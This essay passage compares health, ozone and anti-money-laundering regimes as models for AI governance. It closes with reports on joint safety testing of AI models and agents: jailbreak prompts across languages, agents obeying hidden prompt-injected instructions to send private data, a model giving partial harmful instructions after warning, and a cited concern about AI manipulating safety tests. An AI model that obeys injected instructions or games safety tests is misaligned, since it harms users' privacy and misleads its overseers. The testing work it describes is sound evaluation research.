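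The complaint about vagueness was more reasonable, because phrases such as "equity and solidarity" can mean different things to donors and recipients. But the United States could refuse the new duties by writing a letter, so it is hard to argue that the procedure took away its sovereignty. The amendments took effect for most other countries on 19 September 2025, and WHO counted 182 of the 196 parties as bound by them.

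American withdrawal from the WHO probably mattered more. President Trump ordered it in January 2025, and his government treated it as complete a year later. The United States had been the WHO's largest donor. It rejected new binding duties and reduced its voluntary help in the same year, so it did not turn to assistance as a substitute for common rules.

### The Pandemic Agreement

WHO's members adopted a separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, on 20 May 2025. In the committee vote the day before, 124 countries supported it, none opposed it and 11 abstained. The United States had left the negotiations. WHO describes the Agreement as legally binding, but it will bind only states that ratify it.

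Negotiators addressed the sovereignty objection in the Agreement itself. It states that nothing in it gives the WHO's staff or its director-general authority to direct or change a country's laws or policies, for example by ordering it to close borders to travellers, require vaccination or impose lockdowns. Supporters gave up little by including the clause, since the WHO had no such powers. The clause may have made the treaty easier for already sympathetic governments to defend at home, but it did not bring the United States back.

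The most difficult dispute is over a different sovereignty objection, raised mainly by poorer countries. Around the beginning of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the WHO's laboratories because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. It claimed sovereign rights over viruses found on its territory. Other governments depended on those samples to watch for a pandemic strain. In 2011, the WHO's members agreed on a system that linked sharing flu viruses to access to vaccines and other benefits.

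The Pandemic Agreement would extend this bargain to other pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences. Manufacturers that joined the system would aim to make 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO during a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as a donation. This goes further than ordinary assistance because companies would owe the supplies under a contract.

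Governments left the details to an annex that they have still not finished. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reported in July 2026 that rich countries wanted users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences. Poorer countries feared that a company could then develop a vaccine from their data without anyone being able to enforce its obligations. Ramakrishnan's (2026) *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, written for the campaign group Third World Network, reported that the September talks had still not settled which pathogens the system should cover.

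Another round of talks on the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) ended on 13 November 2026 without a final text. According to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), governments now hope to present the annex to the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, in May 2027. They need to finish it before they can sign or ratify the Agreement, as Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* explained. The Agreement needs 60 ratifications to take effect and has none, so the Regulations remain the main binding rules on pandemics.

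## The ozone treaty and its fund for developing countries

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on gases that destroy the ozone layer, requires every member to phase them out by fixed dates. Unlike the International Health Regulations, it also obliges industrialised members to pay into a fund that covers the extra cost of the phase-out to developing countries.

The most important of these gases were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In the upper atmosphere, CFCs release chlorine, which breaks down the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. A tonne of CFCs does the same damage wherever it escapes, so cuts by one country achieve little if others use more.

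### Deadlines and trade bans

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) originally required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Members then tightened the limits several times. The amended treaty capped these countries' CFC use at 25% of its 1986 level from 1994 and banned it from 1996, except for uses that members agreed were essential, such as asthma inhalers.

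Developing countries had more time to comply if they used less than 0.3 kg per person a year of the first group of controlled gases. The treaty later added controls on two families of substitutes. HCFCs damage ozone less than CFCs do, while HFCs don't damage it but are powerful greenhouse gases.

| Gas | Final limit for most industrialised countries | Final limit for most developing countries |
|---|---|---|
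| CFCs | Zero from 1996 | Zero from 2010 |
| HCFCs | Zero from 2020, with a small allowance for servicing old equipment | Zero from 2030, with a similar allowance |
| HFCs | 15% of the baseline from 2036 | 20% of the baseline from 2045 |

Members do not need a new treaty to tighten the limits on gases already covered. They must first seek consensus, but if that fails, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others, so either group can block a change. The decision binds every member after six months, even those that voted against it. Adding a new gas still requires an ordinary amendment. By November 2026, 176 of the 198 members had ratified the Kigali Amendment on HFCs, according to allAfrica.

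The treaty also restricted trade with countries that did not join. From 1990, members had to ban CFC imports from non-members, and from 1993, CFC exports to them. They also agreed to list products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, and to stop importing these from non-members. A country that refused to join would lose both suppliers and customers. But members could exempt a non-member that met all the treaty's limits and reported its data.

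### Why China and India held out

China and India used few CFCs in 1987, but Chinese factories were already making millions of refrigerators a year. At the treaty's ceiling of 0.3 kg per person, the two countries could together have used about 570,000 tonnes a year, roughly half of what the world produced in 1986. Their refusal to join could have undone much of the benefit of other countries' cuts.

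Both governments argued that rich countries had caused the damage and should pay to end it. They also feared having to buy patented substitutes from the same Western companies that had sold CFCs. The United States at first opposed a new fund, partly because it might set a precedent for climate change, but accepted one shortly before the June 1990 meeting in London. The London amendment created the Multilateral Fund and included a provision that the fund did not prejudge arrangements for other environmental problems.

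Members gave the fund $160 million for its first three years and agreed to add up to $80 million if China and India joined the treaty. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The timing suggests that money mattered, although the trade bans were taking effect in the same years. Both countries used their power to refuse to get better terms, much as Ukraine did before giving up its nuclear weapons.

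The treaty also protects developing countries if donors fail to pay. It states that these countries' ability to comply will depend on finance and technology transfer. A developing country that has taken all practicable steps can notify the treaty's secretariat that it cannot meet a limit because this help was inadequate. Members then can't start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met to consider the case.

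### How the Fund calculates an incremental cost

The Fund must meet "all agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the costs that a country or company would not have had without the treaty. Suppose a factory uses 50,000 kg of HFCs a year to make household refrigerators and wants to switch to a gas that warms the climate less. The costs below are invented.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| New equipment | $600,000 |
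| Minus machines the factory would have replaced anyway | −$100,000 |
| Higher running costs, at $3 per kg | +$150,000 |
| Incremental cost | $650,000 |

The result is $13 per kilogram. UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2025) gives the Fund's normal limit for household refrigeration as $13.76 per kilogram, including up to $5.75 for running costs, so the project qualifies in full. If the new equipment cost $200,000 more, the total would be $17 per kilogram. The Fund would then pay at most $688,000, and the factory would have to pay the remaining $162,000.

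The Fund also pays to train technicians and customs officers, which helps with a capacity problem. When chemical plants close, it can cover dismantling, compensation for workers and lost profits. Paying for lost profits addresses an incentive problem, which most safety assistance does not try to do.

Recipients share control of the Fund's money. In 2025 the committee that approves projects had seven members from developing countries and seven from industrialised ones. The Fund can spend money in a country only if that country agrees. Sharing control in this way makes it harder for recipients to object that donors are running their policies.

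### What the money achieved

UNEP reported that the Fund had approved $4.28 billion for 10,198 projects between 1991 and mid-2025. About 61% of the money went to Asia and the Pacific. The projects eliminated 498,605 tonnes of production and use, slightly more than planned, with each gas weighted by the damage it does to ozone. That works out at roughly $8,600 per weighted tonne, although some of the money paid for work on HFCs. The count comes from the Fund itself and doesn't measure how much companies would have stopped making without its help.

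Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances worldwide, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The amount in the air has fallen much more slowly, because CFCs last for decades. The concentration of CFC-11, used mainly in foam, is about a fifth below its peak in the mid-1990s. Scientists who assessed the ozone layer for the treaty in 2022 expected it to return to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040, and over Antarctica by about 2066.

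Funding is now less secure. The treaty's technical panel estimated that developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, allAfrica reported. In Kigali in November 2026, members agreed on $695 million, down from $965 million in the previous three-year budget. Only $360 million of the new total was new money. The treaty obliges rich countries to finance the Fund, but they negotiate the amount, so assistance can fall short of need even when it is binding.

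### Help first, penalties later

A country can report its own failure to comply, or the secretariat or another member can raise the matter. A committee of ten member states then examines the reasons and recommends a response to the full membership. Members can first offer financial and technical help, then issue a formal caution, and as a last resort suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty, including trading rights and access to the Fund.

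The most difficult early case was Russia, which said in 1995 that it could not meet the 1996 deadline and asked for more time. Russia counted as an industrialised country, so it could not use the Multilateral Fund. The other members supported help from the Global Environment Facility, a separate international fund, but demanded regular data and restricted Russia's CFC exports to other former Soviet states. They did so over Russia's objections.

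Donors later paid to close Russia's CFC plants, and production stopped in December 2000, nearly five years late. In the meantime, smugglers sold Russian CFCs in Western countries. Russia lacked money, but its plants earned export income, so aid without trade limits might have left it with a reason to keep producing. The case doesn't show whether the aid or the trade limits mattered more.

Members still use the procedure, and at their November 2025 meeting they adopted nine decisions proposed by the committee (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025). But the procedure relies mainly on countries' own production and trade figures, which are of little use for detecting a factory that its government doesn't know about or doesn't report.

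### The unexpected emissions of CFC-11

By 2010 countries were reporting almost no production of CFC-11. Old foam and refrigerators still leaked the gas, but scientists expected those emissions to decline slowly. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka and colleagues (2018) found that emissions had risen instead.

The researchers used air measurements from remote stations around the world. The atmosphere held about 5 million tonnes of CFC-11, and sunlight destroyed about 2% of it a year, so without new emissions the total should have fallen by about 100,000 tonnes a year. If it fell by only 35,000, then about 65,000 tonnes must have entered the air. A more careful calculation showed that emissions after 2012 were about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, higher than in the previous decade. Measurements in Hawaii suggested that the gas came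 from eastern Asia.

*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) attributed much of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. Stations on South Korea's Jeju Island and Japan's Hateruma Island had recorded bursts of CFC-11 when the wind came from certain directions. The researchers used weather models to trace the air back and estimated that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This increase, mostly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces, accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. The origin of the rest is uncertain, partly because large areas of the world had no suitable stations.

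In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, said that 18 Chinese foam companies in ten provinces had told it they used CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The Fund had approved $150 million in 1999 to close China's CFC plants, and China had officially ended almost all production in 2007. The money helped close the registered plants but did not stop other producers from making the gas illegally when doing so became profitable.

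Chinese officials inspected more than a thousand companies, closed illegal production sites and tightened controls on the raw materials. The CFC-11 they reported finding was far too little to explain the emissions. Even so, *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park et al., 2021) found that the region's emissions had dropped to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, their level before the increase. Global emissions also fell sharply.

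Independent monitoring was essential because China's official figures had not shown the problem. Laboratories in several countries did much of this monitoring as ordinary scientific work, outside the treaty's compliance system. Because it did not require entering Chinese factories, it avoided the strongest sovereignty objection to inspection.

Chinese enforcement was probably the main reason for the decline, since only the Chinese authorities could raid and close the workshops. The timing supports this, though publicity may have frightened some producers into stopping before inspectors arrived.

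The treaty contributed less directly. Because China had agreed to end production, other governments could raise the emissions as a possible breach of that promise rather than as a complaint about Chinese industry. China's ban on CFC-11 also came from its treaty commitments. But the members never formally found China in breach, and their November 2018 decision asked all countries to maintain the phase-out, without naming China. The threat of suspension may have had some influence, but nobody used it.

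Monitoring is still patchy. KT Press reported a similar gap between official and measured emissions of HFC-23, a greenhouse gas that forms when another refrigerant is made. Since 2020, parties to the Kigali Amendment have had to destroy it "to the extent practicable". In July 2026 the Fund's Executive Committee decided to pilot projects to improve atmospheric monitoring (Multilateral Fund, *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee*, 2026).

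A hidden CFC factory releases gas that other countries can measure. Equivalent monitoring for AI would be difficult to build. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show which model it is training or whether the developer has tested it properly.

### Would the phase-out have happened anyway?

The treaty may have succeeded largely because the problem was unusually easy. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the American company DuPont alone made about a quarter. These companies were also well placed to sell the substitutes. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that controls would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than $1 trillion in benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths, even if no other country acted. The United States therefore had reason to act alone, unlike a country in a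 prisoner's dilemma.

Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, argued that the cuts of the late 1980s fitted a model of countries acting in their own interest, and that the original treaty largely formalized what they were already willing to do. Downs and colleagues raised the same doubt about treaties with good compliance records.

The argument is persuasive for the first cuts in rich countries, but less so for what followed. Substitutes for many uses were not ready in 1987. DuPont had wound down its research on them around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely, and revived it in 1986 as international controls approached. The treaty's deadlines gave companies a guaranteed market for substitutes, so the low prices were partly a result of the rules. Several developing countries also planned to use more CFCs, and the American estimate does not show whether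 an Indian refrigerator factory would have paid to convert.

The CFC-11 episode is further evidence against this explanation. Two decades after industrialised countries switched to substitutes, some Chinese foam makers still found the banned gas cheaper, and small workshops could produce it. Substitutes and a concentrated industry made the treaty much easier to agree on and enforce, but they did not remove the incentive to cheat.

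Frontier AI also has few producers, which should make rules easier to apply. But it has no obvious equivalent of the substitute gases, because a developer that gives up a more powerful model can't simply sell a safer product that does the same job. The Fund was able to compensate chemical companies with a few billion dollars over more than three decades, but compensating AI companies for lost profits would probably cost far more.

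## Money-laundering standards enforced through access to finance

Money laundering means disguising the proceeds of crime so that criminals can spend or invest them. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets the international standards against it. No treaty obliges a state to follow these standards, but more than 200 states and territories have committed to them. If a country ignores them, foreign banks may take longer to check its payments, charge more or stop dealing with it.

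The G7 created FATF in 1989 together with the European Commission and eight other rich countries, including Switzerland and Australia. Its work later grew to cover the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction. It had 39 members in 2022, and its member countries produced about 85% of the world's economic output, according to FATF (2022). Most other countries belong to one of nine regional bodies that apply the same standards.

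### Evaluations and lists

FATF's standards consist of 40 Recommendations to governments, including criminalizing money laundering and terrorist financing and requiring banks to identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious transactions. The Recommendations are not binding, but the UN Security Council has separately made some of the same measures compulsory, such as freezing the assets of people under UN sanctions.

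Experts from other governments examine each country in a "mutual evaluation". They rate its laws and regulations against each of the 40 Recommendations. Since 2013 they have also given 11 ratings for results, such as whether the authorities prosecute launderers and confiscate their money. FATF and the regional bodies publish the reports.

A country faces a further review if its ratings are poor, for instance if 20 or more of its 40 legal ratings fall short. It normally has a year to improve before the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) considers listing it. FATF gives priority to countries with large financial sectors, and agrees an action plan with any country that progresses too slowly. Countries that commit to such a plan go on the "grey list" until they complete it. By April 2022, FATF had publicly listed more than 80 countries and territories, and more than 60 of them had made the required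 changes and left the process.

FATF's "black list" is for countries with serious weaknesses that they have not done enough to correct. In October 2026 it contained Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF cannot punish these countries itself, but under Recommendation 19, governments should make their banks take countermeasures when FATF calls for them. FATF has called for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but only for closer checks on Myanmar.

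Throughout this process, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank help governments draft laws, assess their risks and train supervisors and investigators, and the regional bodies help their members understand and apply the standards. The IMF and the World Bank also carry out some of the evaluations, so the same institution may advise one country and evaluate another.

### Côte d'Ivoire's two years on the grey list

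FATF put Côte d'Ivoire on the grey list on 25 October 2024 for weaknesses in detecting and preventing illegal transactions. The government agreed to an action plan on supervision, investigations, information sharing and enforcement. It strengthened bank supervision, made information on company ownership easier to obtain and cooperated more with foreign investigators. Its police made more use of financial intelligence, and investigations and prosecutions increased, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026).

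On 19 June 2026, FATF found that Côte d'Ivoire had substantially completed the plan. A team then visited to check that the reforms were in use and likely to last, and FATF removed the country from the list on 30 October. Côte d'Ivoire still has to work with its regional body to maintain the reforms, but it has no guarantee of cheaper loans or more investment. The increase in prosecutions is a real change in behaviour, but it doesn't show whether criminals are laundering less money there.

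Monaco left the list on the same day as Côte d'Ivoire. It had been listed since June 2024 (NEWS.MC, *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?*, 2026), about four months longer. The two countries had different plans, so the comparison is weak evidence of which worked harder. But Monaco is one of the richest places in the world and could have paid for better controls before FATF listed it, so training alone would probably not have been enough.

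### How much listing costs

The most alarming estimate comes from Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper. They studied emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017, along with a few richer ones. Their main problem was that investors may leave a country for many reasons at about the time FATF lists it. They therefore estimated an equation of this kind:

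capital inflow = effect of listing + effect of other conditions + the country's usual level + unexplained variation

The "other conditions" included exchange rates, credit ratings, American interest rates and many combinations of these, 2,842 variables in all. That is far too many for an ordinary regression, so Kida and Paetzold first used lasso, a machine-learning method that drops variables that add little to a prediction. They ran it once to find the variables that best predicted capital inflows and again to find those that best predicted listing. They then put both sets into an ordinary regression to estimate the effect of listing.

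Capital inflows were on average lower by 7.6% of gross domestic product (GDP). The data were quarterly, so a country that produces $10 billion in a quarter would receive about $760 million less than expected in that quarter. The 95% confidence interval for this average ran from 4.6 to 10.5%, but individual countries could fall well outside it.

The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. Missing data reduced the sample to 81 countries, 28 of which FATF had listed, and listings made up about 0.7% of the observations. When Kida and Paetzold counted one quarter on either side of the listing instead of three, the estimate fell to 4.8%. They also found signs that domestic investors moved money out before the announcement. No statistical method can adjust for a cause missing from the data, such as a corruption scandal that frightens investors and also worries FATF.

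Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, found a smaller fall in inflows, of 1.3 to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. Comparing flows just before and just after each announcement, they also found an immediate drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Their estimate may differ from the IMF's partly because they tried to separate the effect of the formal listing from the damage already done while banks watched the evaluation. After a country left the list, inflows recovered only 40 to 70% of the loss, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

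Several earlier studies found even less effect. Kudrle saw little systematic effect on bank flows in 38 tax havens, and Balakina and colleagues found no consistent effect on overall bank flows across 126 countries. Collin and colleagues found that listed countries received 7 to 10% fewer cross-border payments, while the number they sent did not change consistently.

The effect may also have changed over time. *Economic Consequences of FATF Greylisting* (Morris, Howell and de Koker, 2021), a draft study for the German development agency GIZ, compared 173 countries from 2000 to 2019. Listing was associated with worse results on several economic measures, especially between 2008 and 2015. From 2016 some of the associations were positive, including the one with stock market value. By then FATF put a country on the grey list only if it had agreed to reform, and investors had come to expect that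 listed countries would soon be removed.

Fear of grey-listing can change policy even if its average cost is modest. Morris and colleagues describe governments that cited the threat to weaken opposition to new laws, and businesses that used the same threat to press reluctant governments. But some of the cost falls on people who had no part in the decision, such as an importer whose bank loses its foreign partner. Lagarda and Verastegui also cite work by de Koker and colleagues that links grey-listing to lower development aid and multilateral lending. If that link is causal, listing may reduce support when a country needs it to carry out its plan.

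### Better laws, weak results

FATF's 2022 review covered 120 countries and territories. It compared their laws with what their authorities achieved.

| Group | Satisfactory laws and regulations | Satisfactory effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| FATF members | 85% | 43% |
| Members of regional bodies only | 73% | 14% |
| All | 76% | 21% |

The figure for laws had been 36% in 2012, so pressure and help together probably changed many laws. Evaluations also prompted governments to act. In a sample of 59 countries, nearly two-thirds had completed their assessment of money-laundering risks in the year before the evaluators arrived, and for more than half it was their first.

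The gap between laws and results comes partly from how FATF measured it. FATF updated its legal ratings when countries passed new laws after their evaluation, but used the original ratings for effectiveness. Some countries may have improved since, but the gap is too large to dismiss. About half the countries had adequate rules on revealing who owns companies, but only 9% applied them effectively. FATF complained of a "tick box" approach to legislation. Prosecutions were still rare in most countries, and authorities recovered a tiny fraction of criminal proceeds.

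Some critics conclude that the system hardly affects crime. Ronald Pol, a researcher in New Zealand, estimated in 2020 that it reduced criminals' finances by less than 0.1%. His figure relies on rough guesses about criminals' earnings and leaves out crimes that the controls deterred, so it probably understates the system's effect. But supporters have no good measure of deterrence either. Lagarda and Verastegui say their results show pressure on the financial system, not a fall in money laundering. They also cite Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that listing can trap developing countries in superficial compliance while harming their economies.

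The poorest countries have the weakest results. FATF's president said in October 2026 that 84% of the outcomes assessed in the least developed countries had the lowest rating for effectiveness (The Tribune, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*). A government under threat can pass a law in months, but it needs longer to develop experienced investigators and judges. At the same meeting, FATF agreed to give these countries more support and to tailor its assessments to their capacity, so they can start with the most useful reforms (The Tribune, *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats*, 2026).

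FATF now tells evaluators that results matter even more than sound laws. This should make superficial compliance harder, but it also makes the standard harder to meet for countries that lack staff.

### A small club and the right to refuse

Critics of FATF object that a few dozen members write rules for the whole world. The complaint was strongest in 2000, when FATF published its first list. None of the 15 places listed, which included the Bahamas, Nauru, Liechtenstein, Israel and Russia, was then a member. Morris and colleagues found that FATF had not fully evaluated each country before listing it, and that it at first paid little attention to whether countries had the capacity to comply. The IMF and the World Bank joined the process because of concerns about politics and development, and in 2002 they agreed a common method of evaluation with FATF.

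FATF has since become more inclusive. The regional bodies take part in evaluations, and listed countries help draw up their action plans. FATF has also grey-listed some of its own members, including Turkey in 2021 and South Africa in 2023. But membership still depends largely on the size of a country's economy and financial sector, so a small state that relies heavily on foreign banks may have little influence over the rules.

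Defenders reply, correctly as a matter of law, that every state remains free to decline. Other governments may also decide how their own banks treat foreign risks. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) explains that American banks' duties come from American law, and that grey-listing alone does not require extra checks on every customer connected with a listed country. Much of the pressure therefore comes from private banks that consider the business too risky or too expensive to check.

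Côte d'Ivoire could have rejected its action plan without breaking any promise to another state, but it would have risked the black list. By contrast, a government that misses a deadline under the International Health Regulations breaks a binding duty and usually faces no penalty. A rule's legal form is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to ignore. A government that avoids binding AI rules to protect its sovereignty could still face non-binding standards that its banks, insurers or suppliers effectively force it to follow.

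Cutting off a country's access to finance is a powerful threat because the country needs foreign banks more than they need it. The ozone treaty's trade bans similarly threatened countries that relied on imported CFCs. The same method would be much weaker against a country that controls technology other countries want to buy.

### Wagman's argument for an AI pact

Shlomit Wagman, who chaired FATF's risk group and led Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, has proposed using the same kind of pressure to control AI. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argued in September that the two countries can agree on preventing catastrophe without trusting each other or sharing values. They could agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI systems doing much more AI research on their own or becoming better at manipulating safety tests. If those signs appeared faster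 than safeguards improved, developers would have to slow or pause certain kinds of work.

Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She aims to make cheating detectable and its consequences severe enough that each side does better by complying. This fits the earlier calculation for two rivals, in which a penalty can deter secret racing only if the chance of detection is high enough.

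She had explained the financial model that May in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (2026). She wrote that FATF, though "far from perfect", had changed behaviour on a large scale without decades of treaty ratification. It combined shared standards with expert review and real consequences, and divided the work between governments and companies. For AI, she proposed that independent panels judge whether states and companies meet agreed criteria. Those that did would gain trust and market access, while the others would face rising costs. She considered an understanding between the United States and China essential, but thought it would also need the backing of a wider group such as the G20.

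FATF's record supports her claim that governments can build pressure without a treaty, but it is weaker evidence that this pressure produces results. FATF's evaluators mostly examine laws, official records and institutions that the host country shows them, and they still find a wide gap between rules and practice. Evaluators of AI safety would find it much harder to catch a developer hiding a dangerous training run.

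Imposing consequences would also be difficult. The United States and China are members of both FATF and the G20, and many other countries depend on their chips and AI models. A wider group could threaten to restrict sales by American and Chinese companies, but its members might hesitate to give up the products. The threat would be more credible if the two countries wanted a pact and used the group to help enforce it, which is why Wagman treats their agreement as essential.

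Speed also matters more in AI than in bank regulation. FATF's current round of evaluations began in late 2025 and will take nearly six years. Côte d'Ivoire needed two years to complete its plan, while frontier developers release new models every few months. Wagman's pact would need evaluators who could spot and report a warning sign before the next model was finished.

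## AI safety assistance so far

Few governments employ anyone who can examine a new AI model as quickly as Wagman's pact would require. The most developed form of AI safety assistance is a network of public bodies that teach one another how to test models, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

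The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes founded it in November 2024. They dropped the word "safety" from its name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Every member except Kenya is a rich country or a group of countries, so the network consists mostly of experts helping other experts.

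Membership in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes creates no legal duties. In its *Mission statement*, the members say they "intend" and "plan" to work together on research, testing and guidance, and hope that countries at all stages of development will share in the benefits of AI.

### The joint tests

Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes learn mainly by testing models together. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a small pilot before the network's first meeting, in San Francisco. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* called the pilot a proof of concept.

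The second test examined whether a model's safeguards work equally well in different languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine members, led by Singapore, tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two models that anyone can download. They prepared 699 prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). They translated most of these into nine languages, including Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili, producing more than 6,000 new prompts. Another AI model graded the answers, and human annotators checked its grades.

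Safeguards were generally a little weaker in other languages than in English, but within about 10 to 15%. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest. In several languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, a model sometimes warned that a request was harmful and then gave part of the instructions anyway.

These results come from a single run in each language and a small number of annotators. Vij and colleagues also did not reveal which model produced which results, so a ministry could not use the report to pick the safer of the two.

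The third test, the network's largest, covered AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the same nine members gave agents simulated tools and watched how they used them. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but the agent would come across hidden instructions to send private data to a stranger. Still others were careless requests, such as posting a file of tweets when one contained a password.

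An agent passed if it refused the criminal tasks, ignored the hidden instructions, and either left out the password or asked what to do. Across nine languages, a large commercial model passed 46% of the tasks on average and a smaller, downloadable one passed 23%. In the earlier test of ordinary conversation, the best scores were about 99%.

The low scores reflect both unsafe actions and incompetence. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not use its tools. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks ended in such technical failures. The French institute concluded that a single pass rate for all the tasks was extremely difficult to interpret.

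A model can also look safe because it is incompetent. The Canadian institute found that hidden instructions were less likely to succeed in Farsi than in English, apparently because the models were worse at following Farsi instructions. It expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improved. A government that tested a model once and still relied on the result a year later could therefore be misled.

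The sample was also small, with each model attempting 156 tasks in each language. If these were a random sample, a pass rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and a gap between two languages would need to exceed about 11 points to be convincing. The larger model passed 57% of tasks in English and 47% in Farsi, a gap of 10 points. Comparing the two languages task by task could measure the gap more precisely.

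Two other models graded the agents. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human annotators on 15 to 36% of tasks and the other on 23 to 41%. When the models disagreed with the annotators, they were usually too lenient. When one task was to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, they rated it harmless. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Automated grading would be most useful to governments with few experts, but it is least reliable in some of the languages their citizens speak.

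Britain led the cybersecurity part of the exercise. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran these tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The testers doubled the amount of text that an agent could process during a task, but the agent solved hardly any more tasks. They also found that agents had run into faults in the test computers on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed. A regulator who looked only at the final scores could have concluded that a model was harmless when the test was faulty.

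### What the members gained

In the third test, members applied lessons from the second. They used two automated graders instead of one and kept the automated grades separate so they would not influence the human annotators. This is modest evidence that the institutes' capacity increased.

They also gained materials they could reuse. Kenya wrote ten tasks about fraud, and Singapore adapted them for Hindi speakers by replacing M-Pesa, a Kenyan mobile payment service, with Airtel Money. The Canadian team found that a small filter model flagged all the Farsi fraud prompts and 96.5% of those about sensitive information. A poor country could afford to run such a filter. But some of those prompts were harmless, so the filter might also block a lot of legitimate use.

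It is unknown whether the danger fell, because the joint tests measured how models behaved, not what developers or governments did with the results. The models tested were also far from the most dangerous ones. Both models in the cybersecurity tests were free to download, and Seah and colleagues warned that the results might not apply to larger commercial systems.

The United States did not take part in the second and third tests, but it stayed in the network and hosted the San Diego meeting. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses the US institute, said the institute would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. A country that gives assistance can have its own interests and still be helpful, but its priorities will influence which methods the others learn.

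The network completed its first guidance in July 2026, 20 months after it was founded. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out how to choose existing tests, run them and record the results. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that the guidance should make evaluations easier to compare.

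The guidance leaves out some of the hardest work. The Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* explains that the guidance does not cover tests of agents, deliberate attacks on a model's safeguards, or studies of how much a model helps people do things they otherwise could not. It also does not explain how to interpret results, so for now a new institute can learn from it how to run a test properly but not how to judge whether the result is a cause for concern. The members plan to pay particular attention to agents next.

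AISI also describes the French institute's advice for evaluators with little money or access. The institute suggests that they first work out what decision the test will inform and what result would change it, then start with quick tests and investigate further only if these reveal a problem. For a country with three specialists, this is probably more useful than a long list of benchmarks.

### British testing by invitation

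A well-staffed national institute can test a model much more thoroughly if the developer gives it access. Before Anthropic released its Fable 5 model on 9 June 2026, it invited AISI, the US government and several private organisations to attack the model's safeguards. Together, they and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours doing so, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

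This is useful evidence about the model because skilled people tried hard to break it before its public release. But the evidence comes from the company selling the model and doesn't separate the British contribution from the rest. The testing also couldn't rule out narrower weaknesses. Amazon researchers found one, and the US government learned of it within three days of the release.

AISI was able to test Fable 5 because Anthropic agreed. Such access lets a foreign institute warn a developer before release, which none of the published joint tests allowed. But an institute does not gain the right to test a developer's next model by being invited to test one.

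### Help for countries with few experts

Most countries have no institute that could join such a network. Their officials often face the more basic question of how to judge the AI systems that companies offer them. IDinsight, a development research organisation, heard several versions of this question at the 2026 AI for Good summit, run annually by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency. IDinsight's answer was to test whether a particular tool, in a particular public service, helps the people it is meant to serve. Such tests can keep a ministry from wasting money, but a tool that helps patients can still leak their records.

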